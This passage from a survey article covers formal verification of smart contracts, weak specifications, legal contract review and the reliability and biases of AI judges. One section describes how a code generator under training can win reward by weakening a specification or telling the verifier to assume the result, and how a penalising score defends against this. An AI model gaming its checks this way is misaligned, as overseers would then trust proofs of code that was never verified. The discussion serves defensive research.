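| Morpho Blue | 1 | 14.2 | 7.8 | 294 | 1.4 |
| Safe | 2 | 18.2 | 7.9 | 293 | 1.4 |
| EAS | 2 | 22.2 | 11.6 | 509 | 2.5 |
| Comet | 6 | 25.7 | 13.3 | 437 | 2.4 |
| Uniswap v4 PoolManager | 1 | 27.2 | 14.7 | 622 | 3.4 |
| Uniswap v3 Pool | 1 | 30.3 | 13.5 | 659 | 3.7 |
| MetaMorpho | 5 | 34.5 | 19.7 | 699 | 3.7 |

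The specifications took another one to five hours each. The researchers ran the whole evaluation within one month on two $200 subscriptions, so they paid at most about $45 per measured proof on average. The computing itself may have cost much more, since a flat fee doesn't rise with use.

Four of the nine proofs needed only the initial prompt. In the other five, people mostly fixed tools, restarted interrupted sessions or decided what the theorem should cover. After 21 hours on Comet, for example, the agent reported a mismatch that could occur only if a caller had more gas than any block can supply. The researchers restricted the theorem to realistic amounts of gas, and the agent continued the proof.

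When developers change a program, they need a new proof, but it can reuse much of the old one. The researchers had agents update the Safe proof for several real changes to its source code. Each update took less than two hours, compared with 18 hours for the original proof, but switching to a different way of compiling the code took 11 hours and 14 human prompts.

Users of these proofs have to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, because the compiler handles some calculations that are too large for the kernel. They also have to trust the researchers' Lean model of the blockchain machine, which had a bug that made certain long memory reads come back empty. The agents working on Safe and Attester got stuck on this bug until the researchers fixed it.

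A proof of this kind also doesn't show that a smart contract is safe. The specification starts as a translation of the source code, so it can repeat the programmer's mistakes. If the programmer forgot to reduce the balance in `withdraw`, the specification would probably omit that step too, and the agent could still prove that the bytecode matches it. To rule out such a bug, someone has to state and prove a further property. For a simple token, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou proved that under the specification, the total supply always equals the sum of all balances. Because the bytecode matches the specification, this also holds for the running program.

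### Specifications that are too weak

Such properties can still leave a lot out. The postcondition of `withdraw` specifies the new balance but not the payout, so a function that deducts 4 coins and pays out 8 would satisfy it. Fu and colleagues' version has a second postcondition that specifies the value of the returned coin.

Language models can write specifications too. Fu and colleagues built a tool that does this for existing Move code, and a formal prover confirmed that the code met the resulting specifications for 300 of 357 functions. Experts had missed about a third of the clauses. But the tool works from the code, so it may describe a bug as intended behavior.

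*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 files that language models had written for 762 programming tasks, to find out how often accepted specifications are weak or wrong. Each file contained a Rust program, a specification, and the material needed to prove that the program satisfies it. Verus, an automatic verifier for Rust, accepted about half of the files.

One accepted program was supposed to return a shortest list from a collection. Its specification required the result to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still satisfy the specification.

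The researchers put 7,081 accepted files through three checks. They looked for empty specifications, such as a precondition that no input satisfies or a postcondition that every output satisfies. They tested the specifications on examples of right outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs. Finally, they compared each generated precondition $P$ and postcondition $Q$ with a reference precondition $P_0$ and postcondition $Q_0$, by asking Verus to prove four implications:

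$$P_0 \Rightarrow P, \qquad Q \Rightarrow Q_0, \qquad P \Rightarrow P_0, \qquad Q_0 \Rightarrow Q.$$

If the first two implications hold, the generated specification allows every input that the reference allows and guarantees at least as much about the output. If the last two hold, the reference is at least as strong as the generated specification. If all four hold, the two are equivalent. In the list example, the second implication fails because [9] satisfies $Q$ but not $Q_0$.

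Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three checks, but the rest were not necessarily wrong. More than half of the flagged files were flagged only because Verus failed to prove an implication, and an automatic verifier can fail to prove something true. Also, 1,599 flagged specifications were provably at least as strong as the reference. About 24% of the accepted files had either a concrete counterexample or a provably empty specification, which is firmer evidence that they were wrong.

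The models in this study included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which are now old, and newer ones probably write better specifications. The results still show why developers shouldn't compare models only by the share of files Verus accepts. With the same workflow, Verus accepted 24 percentage points more of DeepSeek-Reasoner's files than of Llama's, but the two models' specifications were about equally likely to match the references.

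A model judge seems to miss many of the omissions. It gave the accepted specifications an average score of 0.93 out of 1 when it compared them with the code alone, but 0.78 when it compared them with the reference specifications.

The references weren't always right either. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 that looked suspicious, and reviewers found likely defects in 36 of them. One reference, for a function that finds the smallest number in a list, did not require the result to be in the list. All 11 accepted specifications for this task included that requirement, and 10 of them were equivalent to the reference once the researchers added it.

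Professional audits can have similar problems. Bartoletti and colleagues gave GPT-5 the English descriptions of 72 properties from two of Certora's published audits and investigated where its verdicts differed from Certora's. In 12 cases, the English description didn't match the formal property that Certora had checked. For instance, one formal property allowed two values to be equal, but its description did not. In six more cases, Certora had checked a modified version of the program without mentioning this in the audit report. GPT-5 also missed some violations and made mistakes with large numbers, once dividing 6 × 10¹⁸ by 3 × 10¹⁸ and getting 2 × 10¹⁸. But because GPT-5 had only the English descriptions, its disagreements with Certora led the researchers to mismatches that Certora couldn't have detected by checking only the formal version.

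### Training against a program verifier

Weak specifications are especially harmful in training. If a generator can edit the specification, it can earn a reward by making the postcondition trivial, excluding difficult inputs, or telling the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, therefore fix the specification in advance and check that it comes back unchanged. Their score for a submission is

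$$s = \Omega - \mathbf{1}[\text{specification changed}] - 3 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{result assumed}] + 2 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{honestly verified}],$$

where $\Omega$ is the weighted share of the required facts that the verifier could prove, from 0 to 1. An honest attempt that proves 60% of them scores 0.6, and a complete proof scores 3. A program that passes only because the model changed the specification scores at most 0, and one that passes by assuming the result scores at most −2.

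On programming tasks in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, training with this score raised the share of unseen tasks solved with a complete proof from 66.1% to 93.5%. Training with a simple pass-or-fail reward raised it to only 71.0%. On a second benchmark, based on real problems in Python projects, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%.

Those Python proofs are about simplified models of the projects, so they don't guarantee that a repair to the actual code works. When the generator also had to repair the actual code, the share of problems it solved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, according to the projects' own tests.

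Ma and colleagues could keep the specification fixed because each task came with one, but most software has none. One option in that case is to prove a property that almost any program should have, such as that it can't crash with a memory error. But the proof covers only that property, so the program could still return wrong answers.

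## Legal contracts

A contract between two companies resembles a program's specification because it sets out what each side must do. A model judge could therefore check whether a draft is consistent with its own terms and with other written rules, without a reference answer. But lawyers write those rules in ordinary language and sometimes leave their meaning open on purpose.

### One agreement, five checks

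Suppose a Japanese food company orders jars from a glassmaker on these terms:

1. The Supplier will deliver 10,000 jars a month, made to the Buyer's design, for 12 months.
2. The price is ¥40 per jar, or ¥5,000,000 in total.
3. The Buyer will pay for each delivery within 90 days.
4. The Supplier will replace defective jars within a reasonable time.
5. The Supplier's liability is limited to ¥1,000,000.
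6. Either party may end this agreement if the other commits a Material Breach, as defined in clause 9.

A judge needs only the text to check whether the agreement is internally consistent. At ¥40 each, 120,000 jars cost ¥4,800,000, not the stated ¥5,000,000. The agreement also lacks the clause 9 that is supposed to define "Material Breach". The judge can report both faults with confidence, but the text doesn't show whether the unit price or the total is wrong.

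Checking for missing clauses also requires a list of the clauses a contract must have. If the Buyer wants every contract to name the country whose law applies, this one fails the check. Such omissions can be expensive. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, cite an American case in which leaving out a waiver of certain damages led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than 20 times the contract's fee.

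A company's own negotiating rules can be just as firm. If the Buyer insists that a supplier's liability limit be no lower than the total price, clause 5 breaks that rule whichever price is right. If the rule asks only for an "adequate" limit, the judge has to decide how much is adequate, and the company's lawyers might disagree.

The text of a contract may not be enough to decide whether a clause breaks a statute. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a project on AI for Japanese law, lists payment terms beyond 60 days among 26 one-sided problems that it ties to particular statutes, so clause 3 looks unlawful. But the 60-day limit applies only to certain orders that larger companies place with smaller ones. Under clause 1, the jars follow the Buyer's design, which helps to show that this is that kind of order. The agreement doesn't give the size of either company, though, so a judge can't tell from the document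 alone whether the limit applies.

The hardest thing to check is whether a clause is reasonable or enforceable. Under clause 4, two years is plainly too long to wait for new jars. Three weeks might be fine if the Buyer has plenty in stock, but is far too long if its production line has stopped.

### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of language "open texture". *Closing the Loop* (2026) quotes his 1961 book, in which he distinguished a general rule's "core of settled meaning" from its "penumbra of doubt". His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but may or may not cover bicycles, toy cars or a tank used as a war memorial.

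Hart thought closer reading could not settle these cases. A court has to make "a fresh choice between open alternatives" (quoted in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, 2026), and its choice depends on what the rule is for. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) adds that past decisions gradually narrow the doubt. If courts have accepted one week for replacing faulty packaging and rejected six weeks, a lawyer can argue about whether three weeks is acceptable by comparing the circumstances.

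Those decisions bind only some courts, which is one reason the missing governing-law clause matters. A statute can also override the ordinary meaning of a word. The same paper notes that bees are sometimes legally fish, as under California's endangered species law.

Vague words are often deliberate. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), legislators use terms such as "reasonable", "fair" and "unconscionable" to leave decisions to the courts. Companies also use vague terms when they can't foresee every defect, so a verifier that marked clause 4 down for vagueness might be penalising a sensible compromise.

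In the penumbra, where the rules don't settle the case, a model can predict what a court would decide or report that the outcome is uncertain. The labels in AGB-DE, a dataset of German consumer contracts, are predictions. Annotators were told to mark a clause as "potentially void" if they thought a consumer living in Germany could successfully challenge it. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes the dataset's explanation for this wording, which is that only a court can finally decide whether a clause is void.

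Models may be bad at reporting uncertainty. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that they tend to settle on one reading of an ambiguous term.

Written categories can make part of the fairness question more definite. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) sorts consumer terms using a list of suspect types, such as clauses that let a provider change the service on its own or force customers to sue in a distant court. Decision rules learned with Gemini 4 Argon reached 86.0% macro-F1, a score that penalises both missed and false classifications and gives each category equal weight. But the policy also requires judging whether a clause creates a "significant imbalance" between the parties, a phrase that is itself open to interpretation.

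### Finding clauses and contradictions

Much of the research on contract review builds on two datasets from 2021. For CUAD, Hendrycks and colleagues had legal experts mark the passages in commercial contracts that belong to 41 categories, such as governing law and limits on liability. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) contains 607 contracts. A model has to decide whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a statement such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination", and point to the evidence. Clauses that state a rule and then reverse it with an exception made the task harder.

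General models don't always beat specialised ones at this. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) tested ten openly available models on ContractNLI without labelled examples. The best, Gemma-4 26B, reached 81.2% accuracy, 5.7 points below a much older type of model trained on labelled contracts. Larger commercial models would probably do better, but the task only requires working out what a document says.

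To test whether models notice contradictions, Roy Choudhury and colleagues had a language model alter contracts from both datasets, producing more than 7,500 flawed versions. Some contradicted themselves, and some conflicted with American law. The models then had to tell flawed contracts from sound ones without a reference answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90% of the altered CUAD contracts, but its accuracy was only about 48% because it also flagged nearly all the unaltered ones. Some of those flags may have been correct, since real contracts contain mistakes too.

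When the models had to name the law that a flawed clause violated, none got it right more than 14% of the time. All four models are now old, and most were small. The labels are also less authoritative than they look, because the three reviewers who agreed almost perfectly on a sample of the planted flaws were language-processing researchers, not lawyers.

A logic program can do some of this work without false alarms of that kind. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) presents ContractCheck, which lets users build an agreement for the sale of a company from standard blocks. It translates the blocks into logical formulas, and a solver checks these for conflicts. The solver found significant inconsistencies that the researchers had planted in an agreement of realistic size. It can't check an arbitrary contract until someone has translated the prose into formulas.

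### Applying a company's rules

In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) combined a language model with a solver of this kind. They applied 95 negotiating rules from a company's internal guidelines to five non-disclosure agreements. The company's legal team verified the right answer for each of the 475 pairs of rule and agreement. The judges received the rule and the agreement but no reference answer.

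One rule deals with confidential information that a party discloses orally. If the agreement requires written confirmation, the deadline must be no more than ten days. PolicyGuard turns this rule into a formula and a set of true-or-false questions, such as whether the agreement covers oral disclosures and whether the deadline is ten days or less. A language model answers each question from the text, and the solver combines the answers. If the agreement allows 30 days, the solver reports a violation.

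With GPT-4.1 as the language model, PolicyGuard was right 93.4% of the time. The same model was right only 75.8% of the time when it simply read the rule and the agreement and gave a verdict. A judge that always answered "compliant" would have scored 86.5%, because violations were rare. The published scores imply the following approximate error rates:

| Method | Violations accepted | Compliant clauses rejected |
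|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 27% | 24% |
| PolicyGuard | 16% | 5% |

So the solver mostly prevented false alarms. It also made the verdicts more consistent. PolicyGuard gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 97% of the combinations.

About half of the improvement in accuracy came from clearer rules. When Malik and colleagues kept direct prompting but added an explicit version of each rule, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.4%. The solver may also help stronger models less. On a smaller set of 160 decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.0% with the original rules, while PolicyGuard scored 87.1% with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of about three decisions.

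### Models and lawyers on the same contracts

Some industry comparisons favour the models. LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) reports that the best AI tool produced reliable first drafts on 73.3% of the tasks, compared with 56.7% for lawyers. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), which tests a specialised contract model, reports that in earlier work by the same team, general models matched or exceeded junior lawyers at contract review.

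A more careful academic experiment, *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026), tested how people and models fill gaps in contracts. Arbel and Hoffman hid a clause of a real contract, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked participants and models to choose among four outcomes. The hidden clause served as the ground truth. This was a response to critics of legal AI, who had argued that nobody can measure whether a model interprets a contract correctly because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning".

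In one case, a musician cancelled a concert after a fall, and the booking agency still wanted its commission. The hidden clause let the agency keep the commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. Across three such contracts, 465 members of the public chose the right outcome 55% of the time, compared with 59% for 48 lawyers and judges and an average of 88% for six language models.

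The models relied partly on what contracts usually say. When they saw only the contract's title, they were right 68% of the time. In a second test, on 119 recent commercial contracts, their accuracy was 94% when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or market default, but only 60% when it reversed the default. All six models were wrong on the same five contracts, each of which had an unusual clause. On two of these, they all chose the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the mistake. On the other three, one or two models chose a different wrong answer from the rest, and that disagreement could have prompted a closer look.

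A model could probably predict the content of the missing clause 9 of the jar agreement if the parties wanted the usual definition. Its prediction would be much less reliable if they had negotiated an unusual one. Even a perfect prediction of what the parties meant wouldn't show that the clause was enforceable.

Arbel and Hoffman suggest treating a model's prediction as evidence that either side can contest in court. They also propose "Choice of Model" clauses, under which the model's answer would matter partly because the parties had agreed to use it, much as they might agree on an arbitrator.

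### Judges of legal answers

A universal verifier for law would have to grade legal advice as well as contracts. Researchers have tested model judges on this, but usually gave the judge an expert's answer or rubric.

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collects questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Its judge compares an essay with a professor's model answer, using instructions that two legally trained researchers refined. Three language models score the essay, and the lowest score counts. To test the judge, three legal experts independently graded 50 answers on a scale from 0 to 10. Their grades differed by almost two points on average. The judge's grades were furthest from the experts' on answers where the experts also disagreed with one another.

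Scale AI's *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics instead. Qualified professionals wrote its 500 legal and 600 financial tasks, each with 10 to 30 criteria. Other experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. On 101 tasks from the two fields, two experts and several model judges decided whether responses met each criterion.

Only *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, by Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), tests a judge that is given no expert's answer or rubric. The researchers work at Amazon Web Services and Robin AI, which develops contract software. Their judge reads a contract, a question and an answer, splits the answer into claims, and marks each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It also lists important points the answer left out.

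The table compares how closely experts agree with each other and with the judge. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rows use different measures, so the numbers aren't comparable across rows.

| Study | What the judge received | Agreement between experts | Judge compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Professor's model answer | Correlation of 0.70 | Closer than each expert to the other two experts' average on 34–37 of 50 answers |
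| Akyürek and colleagues | Expert rubric | Kappa of 0.59 | Kappa of 0.60 |
| Enguehard and colleagues, correctness | Contract only | Same rating on 77% of answers | Correlation of 0.70 |
| Enguehard and colleagues, relevance | Contract only | Same rating on 53% of answers | Correlation of 0.35 |

With a model answer or rubric, the judges did about as well as another expert would have. That is useful for grading exams, but someone had to do the legal analysis first. Without a model answer or rubric, the judge was fairly good at checking whether claims matched the contract but much worse at judging whether they were relevant to the question. Lawyers also found relevance harder to judge. When they rated separate claims instead of whole answers, their agreement on correctness rose from 77% to 88%, but their agreement on relevance hardly changed.

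The 0.70 correlation for correctness may be too optimistic, because the researchers added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers to the test after finding that the models made few mistakes. On the company's own contracts, the correlation was 0.26, but nearly all the answers there were correct, which tends to make correlations unstable.

A model judge that agrees with most experts can also hide a real legal disagreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models grade 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. All had the official grading rules and a reference answer. Everyone gave similar scores on the ten answers where the rules settled how to grade. On the other five, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two. Most models scored these answers at or near the majority's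 range, and none consistently matched the minority examiner. A developer who picked the model that agreed best with the panel would lose the minority reading, even if a higher court might have preferred it.

### Law written as code

The formal alternative is to write the rules so that a computer can apply them. *Catala* (2021) introduced a programming language for this purpose. Each paragraph of a statute gets its own piece of code, and the language handles general rules with exceptions much as statutes do. A lawyer can therefore compare the text and the code side by side. The paper uses the language for parts of American tax law and for French family benefits.

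A greatly simplified version of the Japanese payment rule could look like this:

```text
limit_applies = buyer_is_larger and made_to_buyers_design
lawful        = not limit_applies or payment_days <= 60
```

For the jar agreement, `made_to_buyers_design` is true and `payment_days` is 90. The program classifies the payment term as unlawful if the Buyer is the larger company and lawful if it isn't. It applies the rule correctly, but someone still has to specify whether the Buyer is larger.

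Once the rules are in code, a computer can test them on far more cases than a lawyer could work through. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that generated hundreds of thousands of different test cases for French and American laws in less than seven hours of computing time. Private agreements can also be written as code. *Formal Verification of Legal Contracts* (2025) translates agreements written in a language called Stipula into Java programs, so that an existing verification system can prove properties of them.

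Clause 4 is harder to encode because "reasonable time" has no fixed value. The parties could replace it with 14 days, but that would change the deal. *XAI-LAW* (2026) instead leaves the meaning of vague terms open. In one of its examples, whether a theft is robbery or snatch theft depends on how closely the stolen object was attached to the victim's body. The program returns a separate result for each possible degree of attachment, and new evidence, such as a photograph of a loosely held handbag, can rule some of them out. *Closing the Loop*, which proposes formally verified law as a reward for training legal AI, suggests that a program could also check whether an argument about a vague term covers every factor the law requires. The program could not confirm that the argument weighs those factors well.

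Language models can do much of the translation into code, though not reliably. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), models quickly turned American tax law into usable logic programs, but the programs had many errors and the results depended heavily on the prompt. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) cites work on European data protection law in which most failures came from choices about how to represent the law rather than from faulty logic. A solver can't detect such errors from the code alone, just as Lean can't check whether a theorem matches what its author meant.

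*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* looks for mistranslations by comparing the decisions that several versions of the same law lead to. Experts can then concentrate on cases where the versions disagree, but they won't notice a mistake that all the versions share. Official test cases provide a more independent check, though few private contracts come with anything similar. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), a system called Mlang passed all 476 usable tests that lawyers at the French tax administration had written for the 2018 tax year.

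Without such tests, people have to compare the two texts, and they may disagree. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), annotators judged whether simplified legal sentences had kept their legal meaning. They agreed only 26% of the time, barely better than chance. The original and simplified sentences were both in ordinary language, so judging a translation into code could be harder.

Courts have the final say on whether code faithfully translates a statute. A court can interpret the statute in a way the programmers didn't expect, and a translation that every expert had approved would then be wrong.

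## How reliable model judges are in subjective fields

No authority can settle whether medical advice is sensible or a story is moving, so researchers can usually test a model judge in such fields only by comparing its judgments with those of people, who often disagree with one another.

### Facts, standards and taste

People often call any task without an answer key subjective, but this lumps together three kinds of question. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a severe headache, and a judge has to assess the response:

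- The response states how often such headaches have a dangerous cause. This is a question of fact, though answering it may take a long search through medical studies.
- The response advises seeing a doctor tomorrow, not going to hospital tonight. Physicians agree that urgent cases need urgent care, but they may disagree about whether this case is urgent.
- The response opens with three sentences of sympathy. Some readers would find this kind and others would find it tiresome, and neither group is mistaken.

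A good study of headaches could show that a judge got the frequency wrong, even if every physician had agreed with the judge. No comparable evidence can settle whether the advice was reasonable or the sympathy excessive. Even the patient's recovery wouldn't prove the advice reasonable, because bad advice sometimes turns out well. On these two questions, a judge can therefore be measured only by its agreement with people.

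Disagreement among people limits how often a judge can agree with them. Suppose 80% of physicians would approve a piece of medical advice. Two physicians picked at random then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A judge that always gives the majority's verdict agrees with a random physician 80% of the time, and no judge can do better. So a judge can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without knowing more medicine than they do. It only has to predict the majority's verdict, even when the majority is wrong.

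### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can also be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a physician and a judge each decide whether 100 responses meet a criterion:

| | Physician: met | Physician: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: met** | 70 | 10 |
| **Judge: not met** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 responses, but a judge that always answered "met" would also agree with the physician on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

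$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the two gave their verdicts independently. Both answer "met" 80% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. The judge that always answers "met" gets 0.

The idea that model judges are as good as people goes back to MT-Bench, a 2023 test in which judges compare pairs of chat responses. Strong model judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 newer judges on the same test. These judges agreed with people 79–85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38–0.51.

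Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one-third. But at that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The percentages leave out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them, which probably explains much of the gap.

People aren't necessarily more reliable judges than models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two language researchers compared 400 pairs of responses and agreed on 66.5% of them (kappa = 0.48).

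A judge's agreement with the labels depends heavily on what the labels record. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench, where the labels record preferences, and 0.88 on JudgeBench, where they record which response is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model, had 0.47 on MT-Bench and 0.28 on JudgeBench. Two judges can therefore predict preferences almost equally well even when one is much better at recognising correct answers.

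### Physicians and HealthBench

HealthBench, which several of the rubric experiments used, is also the main test of how well models judge medical advice. OpenAI released it in May 2025 with 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 physician-written criteria, which a model grader uses to score responses.

To test the grader, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses these 60,896 verdicts, which cover 29,511 cases, most of them judged by two physicians. It reports that in OpenAI's results, the grader's agreement with physicians and physicians' agreement with each other both ranged from 55% to 75%.

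The original grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for physicians compared with one another in the same way. These graders predict a physician's verdict about as well as another physician would, but as the example of the majority shows, their slightly higher scores don't mean they have better medical judgment.

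Graders with similar agreement can still produce different scores. Gemma-4-31B gave one model 6.9 points more on the full benchmark than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1, and 11.6 points more on the hard subset. But it gave the same model 6.4 points less on the subset that uses the 34 common criteria, so no single correction would make the two graders' scores comparable.

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. If the person with the headache had mentioned a recent fall, for example, more physicians might have agreed on what to do. But missing information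 explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is unexplained.

### ProofJudge and Mathlib's reviewers

Mathematicians also share standards but apply them differently. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but Mathlib's reviewers also want it to be clear, general and useful for later work. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) argue that proof quality of this kind depends on the reader, but that many of its components can be made concrete.

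In *ProofJudge*, Caldwell (2026) tested whether models can recognise the quality of changes to Mathlib. He collected 218 changes that reviewers had sent back for revision and later accepted. A judge scored the first and accepted versions separately, without being told that another version existed. It could search the library, and it gave each version marks from 1 to 10 for use of the library, automation, structure, statement and adherence to Mathlib's conventions. A verdict counted as right if the accepted version got the higher total.

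All six judges did better than chance, which would be 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the accepted version 80.8% of the time, Gemini 3.7 Flash 75.2%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 63.5%. The other three got about 70%. In one case, the first version laboriously proved something that followed directly from an existing Mathlib result, and the final version cited that result. Every judge marked the first version down in every run.

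However, Claude Sonnet 5 had also helped select the changes, by picking those whose versions differed significantly. This may have favoured differences it could easily see. Caldwell didn't measure how often a second reviewer would have agreed with the first, so we can't tell how close 80.8% is to the highest score a judge could achieve.

Judges also reversed between a fifth and nearly half of their verdicts when run again on the same changes. If a judge had a 63.5% chance of being right on each change, and its errors were independent between runs, two runs would disagree 46% of the time. Part of the error is therefore probably random, and averaging several runs might remove some of it.

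The task was also easier than a reviewer's job, because one of the two versions was always better. In *MathlibPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) asked models and coding agents to distinguish changes that were ready to merge from changes that compiled but were later revised or never accepted. Even agents such as Codex and Claude Code struggled. Some changes may have stalled for reasons unrelated to quality, but deciding whether a proof is good enough still seems harder than recognising an improvement.

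### Stories and original ideas

Model judges look less reliable for creative writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares ratings by 115 readers and one model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, of 100 stories by people and 100 by language models. The readers and the model rated the stories from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities, without being told who had written them.

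On average, readers gave the human stories 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge gave every AI story a 5 and the human stories an average of 4.90. It rated the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities.

The judge was also bad at predicting which human-written stories readers would like. Its rank correlation with readers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The correlation was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, perhaps because detail is easy to see.

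These results probably make judges look worse than they are. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024. Each story also had only about two readers, so even an excellent judge couldn't have matched their average ratings closely. Most readers were native Italian speakers and could choose an Italian version. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so some readers may have rated prose that was partly machine-written.

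Other results are more favourable. *LitBench* (2025) found that the strongest general-purpose judges did nearly as well as judges trained to assess creative writing. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators on which of two research proposals was more original about 72% of the time, though there were only around 60 comparisons.

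*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that, in subjective fields, well-prompted model judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. The HealthBench results fit this conclusion, but the results on judging stories don't.

The choice of test cases can also make judges look better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 pairs of texts that professional evaluators had scored for creativity, style and emotional resonance. It includes only pairs with a clear gap in score and the support of at least two of three evaluators. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many cases in which tastes differ. A judge could do well on the remaining pairs and still predict poorly what a particular reader would enjoy.

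### Measured biases

Some of a judge's disagreements with people are systematic, caused by features that shouldn't affect the verdict. Newer models have overcome only some of these biases.

**Order.** In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured how many more verdicts changed when they swapped the order of two responses than when they repeated the question unchanged. The difference was 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both older judges. It was at most 6 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

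Some recent judges do worse. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed. A judge can also be very consistent and still have position bias. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when it saw the same pair again, but favoured one position about 69% of the time.

**Length.** Results conflict on whether judges favour longer responses, partly because researchers lengthen responses in different ways. Lukassen and colleagues added padding to the better response, and all five of their 2026 judges too often stopped preferring it. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), where a positive score means favouring the longer response, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12.

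In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and rank all eight answers to each question. The answers varied naturally in length, and an answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on average, even after they adjusted for which model wrote it. Longer answers can contain more useful information, so some of this preference may be justified.

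A confident tone can raise a score without improving the content. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models scored confident job interview answers 3.28 on average and hedged ones 2.61. The size of the effect depends on the prompt. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate response sound more assertive shifted the chance of a changed outcome by 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary prompt and by at most 2 with the most resistant one.

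Emotional language still sways the newest judges. Lukassen and colleagues used a language model to rewrite responses in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and the 2026 judges were no more resistant than the older ones. But the rewriting may also have made the responses less clear, in which case some of the changed verdicts were reasonable.

A model that ranks its own answers highly may be biased, or its answers may be good. Ansari and colleagues separated bias from quality by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. They measured bias as the average rank from the seven other judges minus the rank from the model that wrote the answer. If the others rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is three places.

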